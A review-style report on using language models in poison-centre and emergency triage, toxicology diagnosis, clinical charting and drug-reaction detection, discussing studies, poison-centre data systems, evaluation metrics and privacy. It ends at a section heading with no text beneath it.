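# Language models in emergency triage, poisoning care and the detection of drug reactions

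## How do poison centres and emergency triage work, and what would a language model add?

A poison centre is a telephone service, usually open day and night, that advises the public and clinicians on suspected poisonings. *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026) traces the American service to a Chicago hospital that began advising doctors and nurses by telephone in 1953 and kept its toxicological information on index cards. The United States now has 53 accredited centres, which handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the association that accredits them. Many of the same patients go to emergency departments, where a nurse performs triage, sorting arrivals by how urgently they need care.

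Poison centres and emergency triage both produce a lot of free text. Researchers propose that language models, programs that analyse and generate text, could use it to rank patients by urgency, help clinicians identify a poison and choose its antidote, and find unreported drug reactions. An invented case shows where each use would fit.

### A call about paracetamol

A father rings a poison centre at nine in the evening. His three-year-old daughter spent ten minutes alone with an open bottle of paracetamol syrup (acetaminophen in North America), and he does not know how full the bottle was. She is playing and looks well.

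The girl's healthy appearance is weak evidence that she is safe, because too much paracetamol damages the liver and a child can seem well in the first hours after a serious overdose. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning*, a French expert guideline by Mégarbane, Oberlin and colleagues (2020), distinguishes exposure, meaning contact with a substance, from poisoning, meaning the symptoms or abnormal test results that follow from it. The girl has had, at most, an exposure, so the person on the telephone has to judge the risk of a harm that may never appear.

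That person is a specialist in poison information, a trained nurse, pharmacist or doctor. Health professionals call as well as worried parents. About half of exposure calls to the Minnesota Regional Poison Center come from homes, and more than a quarter come from hospitals, clinics and ambulance crews, according to its *Annual Reports*.

The specialist asks what the substance is, how strong it is, how much could be missing, when the child drank it, how old she is, what she weighs and whether she has symptoms. The specialist uses the strength, missing volume and weight to calculate the largest dose per kilogram the child could have swallowed, and compares it with the dose at which guidelines recommend hospital care. The time matters because some treatments and tests work only during a certain period after the substance is swallowed.

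The first decision is whether the patient stays home or goes to hospital, and developers have already proposed a language model for it. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), the model picks one of the written guidelines that telephone nurses use and answers that guideline's questions from the intake note, rather than choosing the destination itself. Models that chose directly from the note had over-triage rates of up to 0.44 on the full dataset, meaning that they often rated patients as more urgent than they were. On a subset of the cases, the guideline-bound system kept that rate at or below 0.02. Another triage model, *Reason2Decide* (2025), has "Call Poison Center Now" among its possible outputs, so it should refer this father back to the human specialist.

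### Judgement and fixed rules

The New South Wales Poisons Information Centre takes nearly 120,000 calls a year, about half of Australia's total. For *Tele-triaging*, Koh, Wise and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of its specialists, ten of them qualified pharmacists and two pharmacy graduates. The researchers also asked them to think aloud about a short written case in which an aged-care resident had taken heart medicines by mistake.

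The specialists described gathering information, rating the risk and deciding what to do, moving back and forth between these steps during a call. They looked things up in drug references but used no decision-support software. Some of the factors they weighed would be easy to write as rules. For example, they were quicker to send someone to hospital if opioids, insulin or sedatives were involved. Many other factors would be harder to write as rules, including whether anyone would be awake to watch the patient, how far away the hospital was, whether the caller sounded muddled, and whether the story stayed consistent when they repeated it back. One specialist said of the dose that requires referral, "it's not like you can just look at a textbook".

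A fixed algorithm, by contrast, uses set questions and gives the same advice to every caller with the same answers. An earlier audit of the Sydney centre's calls about people aged 75 and over found that patients with similar exposures received different advice, and that more than half of those whom specialists sent to hospital had a severity score of zero at the time of the call. The specialists explained that the score measures present symptoms, whereas they act on how they expect the patient's condition to develop. That is plausible, and it fits paracetamol well. But the interviews cannot show whether the differences in advice came from good judgement or from ordinary variation between specialists, because Koh and colleagues asked specialists to describe their reasoning and did not compare their decisions with what happened to the patients.

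The French guideline gives some support to the specialists' distrust of scores. Its 30 experts recommended against using three severity scores in telephone triage, noting that one overestimates severity and another underestimates it. They also wrote that no existing decision rule can confirm that a poisoning is benign.

*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control*, a conference poster by Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026), compares two rule-based public websites with specialists on 800 low-risk cases that one poison centre had handled. The specialists had advised 93% of these patients to stay at home. One website, webPOISONCONTROL, did so for 62%, and the other, PoisonHelp, for 17%. Both told nearly all the rest to ring a poison centre, so the rules achieved safety mostly by handing cases over to people. Dangerous disagreement was rare. Of the 60 patients whom specialists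 had sent to hospital, webPOISONCONTROL advised three to stay at home, and a review found that the specialists had been over-cautious in referring two of those three. Toxicologists entered the cases, which probably made both sites perform better than they would for the public, and the poster's contact address belongs to the organisation that hosts webPOISONCONTROL.

A language model falls between the two. It can process a sentence such as "grandmother is staying the night but doesn't drive", which a fixed form has no box for, but only if somebody has written it down.

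### At the hospital

Suppose the specialist cannot rule out a harmful dose and sends the girl to the emergency department. A triage nurse there assigns her a level. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, which means level 1. A high-risk situation, new confusion or severe pain usually means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the visit will need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4, none for level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient to a more urgent level. A cheerful three-year-old could be given level 4 if the nurse considers only the single blood test, or level 2 if the nurse treats a possible overdose as high risk. Giving her a less urgent level than she needs is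 called under-triage.

Large studies have tested language models on this second decision. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki.

Next the doctor needs to identify the poison. Here the doctor can read it on the bottle, but an unconscious adult may arrive without one. Doctors then look for a toxidrome, a pattern of signs typical of one class of poison. Pinpoint pupils, slow breathing and deep drowsiness, for instance, point to an opioid. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Emergency Department, ICU and Inpatient Clinical Pathway* suggests calling the poison centre early, and its later steps include a toxidrome check, laboratory tests and antidotes. Identifying the poison is the third place where a model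 could help, and *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (2026) addresses this task.

An antidote is a treatment that counteracts a particular poison. Mégarbane and colleagues use the word narrowly, for drugs with a clearly established effect on how the body handles a poison or on how the poison acts. Naloxone displaces opioids from their receptors. Acetylcysteine restores the substance the liver uses to neutralise paracetamol's toxic by-product, and it protects best when started early. To decide whether the girl needs it, the hospital measures the paracetamol in her blood, which automated equipment can do within two hours. Doctors then use a chart, the Rumack–Matthew nomogram, to plot the concentration against the hours since she drank the syrup, and treat her if the point lies above a line. The chart does not suit repeated doses, and if the time is wrong, the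 point will be in the wrong place.

In a known, single paracetamol overdose, treatment decisions depend mostly on the laboratory result and the chart, so a model can add little beyond checking that someone has ordered the test and asked when the overdose was taken. It would help more when nobody suspects paracetamol. According to the French guideline, a paracetamol test is useful in patients who are unconscious or whose account is unreliable, and a program that prompted staff to order one could catch a treatable overdose that causes no toxidrome.

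The last step is writing up the case. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, studied models that drafted the first senior ward-round record for patients with acute poisoning.

### What human advice achieves

A language model that gave poisoning advice would have to compete with poison centres, and the best evidence for those centres concerns unnecessary emergency visits. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a study by Liam McLoughlin and colleagues of children under six whose families took them to New Jersey emergency departments in 2022 after an accidental exposure, without first calling the poison centre. Two toxicologists independently reviewed 348 cases drawn at random from 1,436, using only what a parent could have said over the telephone. They judged that 38% of the children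 definitely did not need emergency evaluation and another 27% probably did not, about 65% in all. A 1983 study had put the figure at 63%. The toxicologists' judgements are opinions about hypothetical calls, and the sample includes only children whom emergency departments reported to the centre. Even so, the result shows why over-triage matters, because a tool that sent every child to hospital would miss no poisonings but would spare none of these families an unnecessary visit.

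Metz and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent on American poison centres returns $16.77 in benefits. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from about $13 to $29. America's Poison Centers funded the study.

Evidence on survival is harder to interpret. In *Medical Toxicology Consultations and Mortality Among Patients With Poisonings in the PICU*, Wax, Culbreth and colleagues (2025) analysed 52,836 children and young people with poisonings in American paediatric intensive care units, of whom 2,857 saw a medical toxicologist at the bedside. Of the patients who saw a toxicologist, 0.8% died in intensive care, compared with 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other factors, the odds of death were 69% lower with a consultation (odds ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55). The difference persisted when the researchers included only patients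 with access to a toxicologist.

That is a large difference, perhaps too large for advice alone to explain. Hospitals did not assign consultations at random, and the consulted patients were less likely to need a ventilator on the first day (26.0% against 32.4%). The database also did not count telephone advice from a poison centre as a consultation, so the comparison group may include many patients whose doctors had called one. The study therefore provides little evidence about telephone advice. *Association between bedside medical toxicology consultation and hospital triage and resource utilization* (2026) also treats telephone advice as a separate model of care.

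Mégarbane and colleagues found no study good enough to show conclusively that calling a poison centre helps identify the poison, reduces illness or improves survival. They still advised calling in severe or complex cases, as expert opinion, and cited several studies in which calls avoided hospital visits. So although a language model that agrees with specialists 95% of the time matches a respected standard, we can't use that figure to estimate how many lives it would save.

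### What a language model is, and how developers adapt one

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces an answer, a summary or a label by repeating this prediction. Training favours plausible continuations, so a model can produce a wrong dose as fluently as a right one.

The simplest way to use a language model is prompting, in which the user writes the case and the instructions into the input without changing the model itself. For example, the input could contain a nurse's note, a description of the five ESI levels and a request to choose one.

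Fine-tuning changes a model by continuing its training on examples of one task, such as triage notes paired with the levels that nurses chose. The tuned model learns the nurses' habits as well as their skill. A model fine-tuned on the Sydney centre's records would learn from inconsistent advice, often without the social details that might explain the inconsistency, because some specialists recorded those details more fully than others.

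Retrieval-augmented generation gives an unchanged model passages from a trusted source before it answers. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, built such a system on LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health. They split 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 segments. For each question, a search program finds the relevant segments and passes them to the model. Clinicians can check the passages, and editors can update them. But if the search returns the wrong passage, the answer may be wrong and still look well sourced.

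### How researchers score the answers

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hospital notes describe a drug reaction and a model has to find them. The counts are invented.

| | Reaction in the note | No reaction in the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model passes over the note | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds: 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 40 of 60, or 67%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 930 of 950, or 98%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

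F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. Plain accuracy misleads when cases are rare, since a model that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of these notes. Precision also depends on how common the cases are. With the same recall and specificity but only 5 reactions in 1,000 notes, the model would find 4 and raise about 21 false alarms, and precision would fall to 16%.

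Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate triage, because it counts every wrong level as one error, even though rating a level 1 patient as level 5 is far worse than rating the same patient as level 2. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language processing for emergency care and found that most triage studies ignore the order of the levels. Of the 46 papers, 24 used past records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and one collected data alongside live care. None reported use in a working emergency department.

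### The three proposals

The first proposed use is triage, in which a model would take the text of a call or an arrival note and suggest to a clinician, or directly to the public, how urgent the case is. The hope is that fewer seriously ill patients would wait too long and fewer healthy toddlers would be taken to hospital unnecessarily.

A language model could also speed up decisions about antidotes. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* that poisoning symptoms are often nonspecific, the window for antidotes is narrow and access to toxicologists varies widely between hospitals. A model would combine the history, signs and test results into a short list of likely poisons and retrieve the relevant treatment guidance. This would help most where no toxicologist is on hand, but mistakes there may also go unnoticed.

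The third is the detection of drug reactions. Regulators depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which clinicians and patients send in voluntarily, and many suspected reactions are recorded only in a patient's notes. A model could search those notes, but it would have to distinguish adverse drug events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse drug event is any harm from the use of a drug, including overdose and error, while an adverse drug reaction is harm at a normal dose. If the syrup damages the girl's liver, that is an event but not a reaction. If a patient who took an antibiotic exactly as prescribed develops liver damage because of it, that is a reaction, and possibly one that nobody knew about. Both notes may contain the words "drug" and "liver injury", and a program that cannot tell them apart will make reactions like the second hard to find among cases like the girl's.

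## How do calls and visits become records, and can a language model write them?

A program that searches records for poisonings or drug reactions can find only what somebody wrote down. At least three people would write about the three-year-old and her paracetamol syrup: the specialist who took her father's call, the triage nurse and the hospital doctor. The largest American collection of poisoning cases holds very few of the sentences that such staff write.

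### From a telephone call to codes

The National Poison Data System (NPDS) is the United States database of coded poison-centre cases. America's Poison Centers, which owns it, reports that it receives new data every 4.97 minutes and has over 83 million records.

Ideally the specialist who handles the call also codes it, choosing values from fixed lists. AAPCC's *NPDS Coding Users' Manual* (2014) defines those lists. (AAPCC, the American Association of Poison Control Centers, is the former name of America's Poison Centers.) The association issued a newer edition in 2022, so some codes may have changed. Under the 2014 rules, the father's call would turn into something like this:

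| What the specialist learns | What goes into NPDS | What only a written note can hold |
|---|---|---|
| The girl is three years and nine months old | Age 3, unit "years" | Her exact age |
| She drank paracetamol syrup | A seven-digit code for the brand, strength and form | Any doubt about which bottle it was |
| Her father does not know how full the bottle was | A quantity | How the specialist worked out the largest possible dose |
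| She was alone with it for ten minutes | Reason 1, "Unintentional - General" | How she got hold of it |
| She is playing and looks well | No clinical effects | What her father saw that reassured him |
| She needs to go to hospital | Referred by the poison centre, with a code for the hospital | How far away it is and who will drive |

Centres must also write a narrative for each case, but they keep these narratives themselves and set their own rules for writing them. AAPCC accepts that many are brief. It can ask for de-identified copies, mainly for quality audits. The national database therefore consists mostly of codes, and the text that a language model could use best is spread over more than fifty organisations.

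Some codes look more exact than the knowledge behind them. If a caller knows the brand of a medicine but not its strength, the specialist may pick a strength arbitrarily. A symptom that is missing from the list is coded as "other". If the patient was taking a medicine at a different time and it probably played no part in the reaction, the specialist mentions it only in the narrative and doesn't code it. That is sensible for handling the call, but it makes the coded data less useful for finding unknown drug interactions, which may involve medicines that nobody suspected.

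The outcome code can be a prediction. When a centre follows a patient until the result is clear, the specialist records no effect, minor effect, moderate effect, major effect or death. Otherwise, the specialist records what would probably have happened. In an AAPCC example similar to the girl's case, a child swallows at most 80 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight, the maximum amount is certain, and the call comes within 30 minutes. The centre may decide not to ring back, and the specialist then codes the outcome as "minimal clinical effects possible". A model trained to predict outcomes from such cases would partly learn to predict what specialists expect.

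### What the 2024 figures count

American poison centres handled 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. The rest of the year's 2.4 million cases were mostly requests for information, along with 34,919 animal exposures and 5,082 confirmed non-exposures.

A caller's report is enough for a case to count as an exposure. To reclassify it as a non-exposure, the specialist needs reliable and objective evidence that nothing happened, such as finding all the missing pills. A negative blood test is not enough, because the dose may have been too small to detect. So if the girl never drank any syrup but nobody could prove it, she would remain among the two million. America's Poison Centers requires outsiders who publish from the database to print a warning. The wording, given in its *NPDS Non-Member Data Request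 Form*, includes a statement that the association cannot completely verify every report.

Most exposures are mild. In 83% of them the substance was nontoxic or minimally toxic, or the patient had at most a minor effect, and two thirds of patients stayed where they were without medical treatment. The reasons differ a lot by age:

| Reason for exposure, 2024 | Under 6 | 13 to 19 | 20 and over | All ages |
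|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 99.2% | 35.6% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| Intentional | 0.0% | 60.2% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Adverse reaction | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Of the intentional exposures, 7.6% ended in a major effect or death, compared with 0.3% of the unintentional ones. Good performance on the average case in this database would mainly show that a model can handle unintentional exposures, such as those of toddlers to cleaning products.

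The 2.5% for adverse reactions comes to roughly 52,000 cases, but not all of them are useful for finding new drug reactions, because they include reactions to food and cosmetics. The definition is close to the usual one for an adverse drug reaction, since it requires normal or recommended use, but some of its boundaries are odd. A drug that fails to work at its usual dose counts as an adverse reaction. An allergic reaction in a patient who received a drug by mistake, despite a known allergy to it, counts as a therapeutic error. If a patient gets a rash from the acetylcysteine given for an overdose, the specialist normally codes the rash as an effect of treatment and leaves the overdose as the reason for the call, so a researcher who pulled out only the "adverse reaction" cases would miss the rash.

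The database also can't show the exposure rate for the whole population. National Capital Poison Center calculates that centres managed 609 exposures per 100,000 people, but this is a rate of contact with poison centres, and calling them is voluntary. Parents who are sure that a mouthful of toothpaste is harmless may not call, and an emergency doctor who treats opioid overdoses every day may not either.

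NPDS misses many of the most severe poisonings. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, reports 75,791 poisoning deaths in the United States in 2024. In NPDS, major effects and deaths together made up 1.8% of exposures, or about 38,000 people. Even if all of them had died, the database would hold only about half of the deaths.

Trends are hard to read for the same reason. If calls about a sleeping pill double, the pill may have become more dangerous, more people may be taking it, or a news story may have prompted more calls. The count also leaves out people who used the webPOISONCONTROL website, so a shift from telephone to website would look like a fall in exposures. Reports to drug regulators are voluntary too and share most of these weaknesses.

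### What hospitals write down

Medical toxicologists, doctors who specialise in poisoning, keep a much smaller and more detailed collection of records through the Toxicology Investigators Consortium (ToxIC), a research network of the American College of Medical Toxicology (ACMT). Participating sites agree to enter every bedside or telehealth consultation, according to ACMT's *ToxIC Core Registry*. In 2024 they entered 8,868 cases, about one for every 236 human exposures in NPDS.

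The toxicologist enters the suspected substances, the signs, any toxidrome, selected test results, the antidotes and the outcome. These entries rest on an expert's assessment of the patient, which makes them better evidence than a telephone report. But the registry covers only patients whose doctors consulted a toxicologist, and most toxicologists work at large teaching hospitals. The toxicologist may not have met the patient, and about a third of the 670 telemedicine consultations in 2024 were reviews of the chart alone. The list of substances also depends heavily on what patients admit or remember, and they often leave out drugs.

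By contrast, every emergency patient gets a triage note, which the nurse writes within minutes of arrival, before any test result. The girl's note might contain only her vital signs, a triage level and the words "possible paracetamol ingestion, alert, playing". If her father later remembers that the bottle was nearly empty, that detail goes into someone else's note. Triage notes are therefore reasonable for testing whether a model can rank patients on arrival, but they are a poor source for establishing what a patient took.

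The doctor's notes come later and are the longest. They are usually the only record that shows how the illness developed and why the doctor settled on a diagnosis. They also contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared ward-round records written by senior physicians with the earlier notes on the same patients and found an average of 1.38 errors per record. One physician had miscopied "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart). Others had confused milligrams with grams or entered the wrong date. One record listed blood-pressure drugs that the patient had never received, and a model searching for drug reactions could not detect this error from that record alone.

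### GPT-4 and the poison-centre chart

Much of the loss happens because a specialist has to talk and type at the same time. A language model could draft the record from the conversation. *Use of large language models to optimize poison center charting* (Matsler, Pepin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

In one study, GPT-4 worked from transcripts of real calls from hospitals to a poison centre, with identifying details removed. Given one standard prompt, it wrote a summary of each call and filled in tables of vital signs, test results, treatments and recommendations. Seven reviewers, including medical toxicologists and specialists in poison information, graded the summaries from 1 to 5 on whether they could go into the medical record. They also chose between the original chart and GPT-4's.

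The median grade for 80% of the summaries was high enough for them to enter the record unedited. GPT-4 put 91% of the data points into the tables correctly. The reviewers preferred its charts to the existing ones, even when they judged that its chart needed correction before it was acceptable. Often the correction meant adding or deleting a word or phrase.

Accuracy of 91% can still leave errors in many charts. If a chart has 20 data points and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.91^20, or about 15%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult calls, so more than 15% of charts would be error-free, but a specialist would still have to check every table. The percentage also gives equal weight to a missing temperature and a wrong paracetamol level, though only the wrong level could lead to a patient not getting the antidote.

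The grades themselves were shaky. Reviewers saw three cases twice, and some changed their scores. The agreement of reviewers with their own earlier grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.6. Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.6 means that reviewers gave the same verdict 80% of the time. So perhaps one verdict in five would change on a second reading, though this estimate is rough because only three cases were repeated. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few percentage points between two models would mean little.

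Matsler and colleagues acknowledged the weak consistency and the small number of cases. Another limit is that the calls came from hospitals, where one professional reads out blood pressures and test results to another. These are among the most orderly calls a poison centre receives, and a frightened parent talking over a crying child would be a harder test. The team planned a prospective trial next, in which the model would write charts as calls came in. That trial could measure how much time specialists save after checking the drafts, since saving time is the main reason for wanting such a tool.

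### Ward-round records for 256 poisoned patients

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with newer models, on a different document: the senior physician's first ward-round record, which in Chinese hospitals sets out the diagnosis and plan for the rest of the stay. They studied 256 patients admitted to Taihe Hospital in Hubei with acute poisoning in 2023 and 2024. For each patient, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 wrote the senior physician's record from the first progress note and the attending physician's record. Three senior emergency physicians graded the models' records and the real ones without knowing who had written which. They scored the case summary, diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, treatment plan and prognosis out of 5 points each.

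| Type of poison | Patients | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 110 | 24.23 | 23.34 | 23.79 |
| Pesticides | 48 | 23.92 | 22.78 | 23.77 |
| Gases | 32 | 24.42 | 24.29 | 23.95 |
| Biological toxins, such as wasp stings | 31 | 23.97 | 22.53 | 24.26 |
| Other | 35 | 24.01 | 23.70 | 23.80 |
| All | 256 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |

DeepSeek did better than the physicians overall and on drug poisoning. On pesticides and biological toxins it did about as well as they did, and GPT-5.1 did worse than both. The three did not differ reliably on gases or on the mixed group. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek learned more Chinese toxicology in training. That may be so, but the gap between the models could also partly reflect the set-up, because DeepSeek ran through a programming interface at a low randomness setting, while GPT-5.1 ran through the ordinary website.

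All of these averages are close to the maximum of 25, and the overall gap between DeepSeek and the physicians is about a quarter of a point. The scores for the separate parts are more informative. The physicians did better on the diagnosis (4.86, against 4.69 for DeepSeek and 4.43 for GPT-5.1), and GPT-5.1 tended to list the right answer among the alternatives instead of as the main diagnosis. The models did better on prognosis, which busy physicians may keep short. On the case summary, the physicians scored 4.96 and DeepSeek 4.90. The paper's main table swaps these two figures, but the totals add up only with the figures as given here.

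DeepSeek had the best grades but made the most errors, 2.56 per record, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 1.38 for the physicians. Most of the difference came from omissions by the models, which left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations. Invented content was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly one instance in every four records. The physicians' rate of invention may be too high, because the graders checked against the earlier notes and could have counted as invented anything new that a senior physician noticed at the bedside.

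DeepSeek explained a superficial scratch on the arm of a patient with depression by inventing a skin condition that was not mentioned in the notes. This small error could matter because, in a patient admitted for poisoning, such a scratch might be a sign of self-harm. GPT-5.1 ordered a lower level of nursing than a critically ill patient needed.

The graders also rated how much harm each record could do. They judged that 8 of DeepSeek's records, 5 of GPT-5.1's and 2 of the physicians' could cause permanent harm or worse. Zhu and colleagues report that these counts differ significantly (p = 0.02) and that the average harm scores do not (p = 0.38). Neither result matches the numbers in the paper. With 256 records in each group, the counts give a chi-squared value of about 3.7 and a p-value near 0.16. The average harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, were 0.82 for DeepSeek, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and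 0.45 for physicians, and given the reported spread, that difference is far too large to be chance. So the models' records were rated more harmful on average, but there were too few very dangerous records to tell which of the three produced the most.

Graders in both charting studies liked text that contained errors. The text looked complete and was well organised, and omissions are hard to see. That is a problem for the usual safeguard of having a senior physician review every draft, which Zhu and colleagues also recommend. A reviewer who knows the patient might notice that an abdominal finding is missing, but one reading quickly at the end of a shift probably would not.

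### Can a model assign the codes?

The manual defines a right answer for each case, which seems to make codes easier to check than prose, but that answer can depend on a detail of intent. Someone who misreads a label and mixes bleach with ammonia is coded as unintentional misuse. Someone who mixes bleach with another cleaner to make it stronger is coded as intentional misuse, and a child in the house who breathes the same fumes is coded as an environmental exposure. All three could have the same cough and nearly the same transcript.

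Some evidence comes from a related task, classifying overdose deaths from free-text reports. Researchers fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text, to do this. It reached an F1 score of 0.966, averaged over the categories, on external data, and did better than several larger general-purpose models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3. But a death report describes a finished investigation, whereas a poison-centre call often ends before anyone knows the outcome. If nobody follows up, a model has no outcome to code.

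NPDS runs automatic checks on incoming codes. It rejects impossible combinations, such as a patient who was on a ventilator but never left home, and flags unlikely ones, such as a suspected suicide attempt by a six-year-old. These checks would catch some of a model's mistakes, but they would miss it entering "unintentional misuse" instead of "intentional misuse".

Replacing human coders with a model would also distort the trends. If forty centres adopted a model that assigned "intentional misuse" slightly more often than their staff had, the national figures would show a rise in misuse that never happened. Centres could guard against this by having people and the model code the same calls for a few months and publishing the differences.

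### Privacy and access

Poison centres promise confidentiality (RAND, 2026). Some callers have taken illegal drugs or tried to kill themselves, and some would probably not ring if they thought a recording would go to a technology company. To use an outside model, a centre has to send a transcript or a note to the company running it, which may store the text for some time.

The usual answer is to remove the identifying details first, as both charting studies did. One route under HIPAA, the American law on health records, is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most dates and voice prints. An unaltered recording therefore doesn't count as de-identified by this route, even if nobody says a name. Dates matter in toxicology, but a program can replace them with intervals such as "four hours after the dose", which keep the timing the doctor needs.

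Deleting identifiers protects people less well when the event is unusual. If a family of four in a small town is poisoned by wild mushrooms and the local newspaper reports it, readers could still identify them from a transcript without names. Free text also contains many details that no list of identifiers covers, such as a caller's job or a neighbour's quarrel. Automatic tools miss some names, and a tool set to miss fewer might delete a drug's brand name because it looks like a surname. In daily use, the centre must also keep a key that links each finished chart to the right patient.

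American hospitals can instead send identifiable text to a company that signs a contract accepting HIPAA's duties. An ordinary chat website normally doesn't include such a contract. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 through such a website, with its memory off and the history cleared before each case. This kept one patient's details out of the next patient's record, but the text still reached OpenAI's servers, so it mattered that they had removed the identifiers.

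A hospital or centre that runs a model locally keeps a copy on its own computers, and the text never leaves them. This is possible only if the developer publishes the model for download. DeepSeek publishes V3.2-Exp, but it is so large that it needs an expensive server, and Zhu and colleagues used it over the internet. They count it as an advantage that a Chinese hospital can use DeepSeek without sending data abroad. A hospital in Europe or America would have to send its data abroad to use the same service.

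A local copy also helps with safety, because the hospital can test one version and keep using it. Companies can update their models, so Zhu and colleagues generated all their records within one week in case a change came partway through. But a hospital with its own copy must handle security and maintenance, and it still has to decide which staff may read the transcripts. A fine-tuned model can memorise and repeat passages from its training text, so one tuned on patients' notes needs the same protection as the notes.

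It takes researchers longer to get this text. America's Poison Centers releases NPDS data on application, and under its *NPDS Member Data Request Form 2026* (2026) even member centres must wait until January 2027 for the written summaries of deaths in 2025. To get the narratives, a researcher would have to ask the centres that hold them. A local model could make that easier, since each centre could run the same model on its own narratives and send back only the codes or counts.

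## Can a language model rank emergency patients by urgency?

Emergency departments store each triage note with the urgency level the nurse chose, so researchers can test a language model on past patients. In 2024 Williams, Zack and colleagues used records from more than ten years of adult visits to the University of California, San Francisco. They drew 10,000 pairs of visits in which the two patients had different ESI levels, gave a general-purpose model both clinical histories, and asked which case was more serious. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, the model chose correctly in 8,940 pairs, or 89%, which was comparable to a physician who reviewed a subset. An older model reached 84%. When one patient was level 1 and the other level 5, accuracy was 100%.

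The model did this without vital signs or examination findings, but it probably had help that triage nurses don't get. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* that the histories came from notes clinicians wrote after triage. A doctor who already suspects a heart attack writes a different history from a nurse who has listened to a patient for two minutes.

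### Why pairs are easier than levels

A triage nurse has to give each patient a level, which is harder than deciding which of two patients is more urgent. Guessing gets half of all pairs right but only a fifth of levels. Comparing pairs also hides consistent errors. If a model rates a level 2 patient as 1 and a level 4 patient as 3, both levels are wrong but the order is right.

The San Francisco study also left out pairs of patients at the same triage level, which are the hardest to put in order. In a sample of 3,000 visits to one Hong Kong hospital, 57% of patients were at the middle level and 35% at the one below it. Two patients drawn at random from that sample would be at the same level about 44% of the time.

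A department could in principle build a full ranking out of pairs, but the answers may not fit together. A model can put patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens with a coefficient of consistency:

consistency = 1 − (number of circles found / largest number possible)

If a model answers at random, about one in four groups of three patients forms a circle (A is more urgent than B, B than C, and C than A), which gives a consistency score near 0. The researchers tested three small models on 500 American emergency patients. Comparing every pair would have taken 124,750 questions, so they asked about 40% of them. The Llama model contradicted itself least within a run, but its rankings changed most between runs, so consistency within a run does not guarantee a repeatable ranking. The Qwen model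 contradicted itself most within a run, but its rankings changed least between runs.

### What the model gets and what it is marked against

In most studies, researchers now ask the model directly for an urgency level. In the Thessaloniki study, Nedos and colleagues gave seven chat models each patient's age and symptoms, plus the vital signs and level of consciousness if staff had recorded them. They used a single prompt to ask for an ESI level from 1 to 5, the clinic the patient should go to, and whether the patient would need admission. In other studies, the model also gets the patient's past illnesses or a transcript of the triage conversation. A triage nurse can also see whether the patient is grey and sweating. A member of the public asking a chatbot usually has no measured pulse or blood pressure to give it.

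The researchers then compare the model's level with one assigned by a person, which is also a quick prediction. Experts disagree about these human levels. When three senior emergency doctors in Lille read the same 657 triage transcripts, they initially disagreed on 155 (24%).

Suppose a model is scored on how often it matches the nurse's recorded level, and that level is right for 80 of 100 patients. A model that was right about all 100 would score 80%, while one that copied all the nurse's levels, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Above about 80%, a higher score would mean closer agreement with the nurse and possibly worse triage.

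Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several experts to agree on a level afterwards. But these experts, like the model, see only the written record. If the nurse on duty rated a patient as more urgent because of how the patient looked, the experts may mark the nurse wrong.

Researchers can also compare a model's urgency level with what happened to the patient. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) sorted Hong Kong patients into those who had a life-threatening course, those who needed substantial treatment or a hospital bed, and those who needed neither. This standard is closer to the purpose of triage, but it is also flawed because the nurse's level affects how soon a patient gets treatment and perhaps how much.

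### Tests on past records

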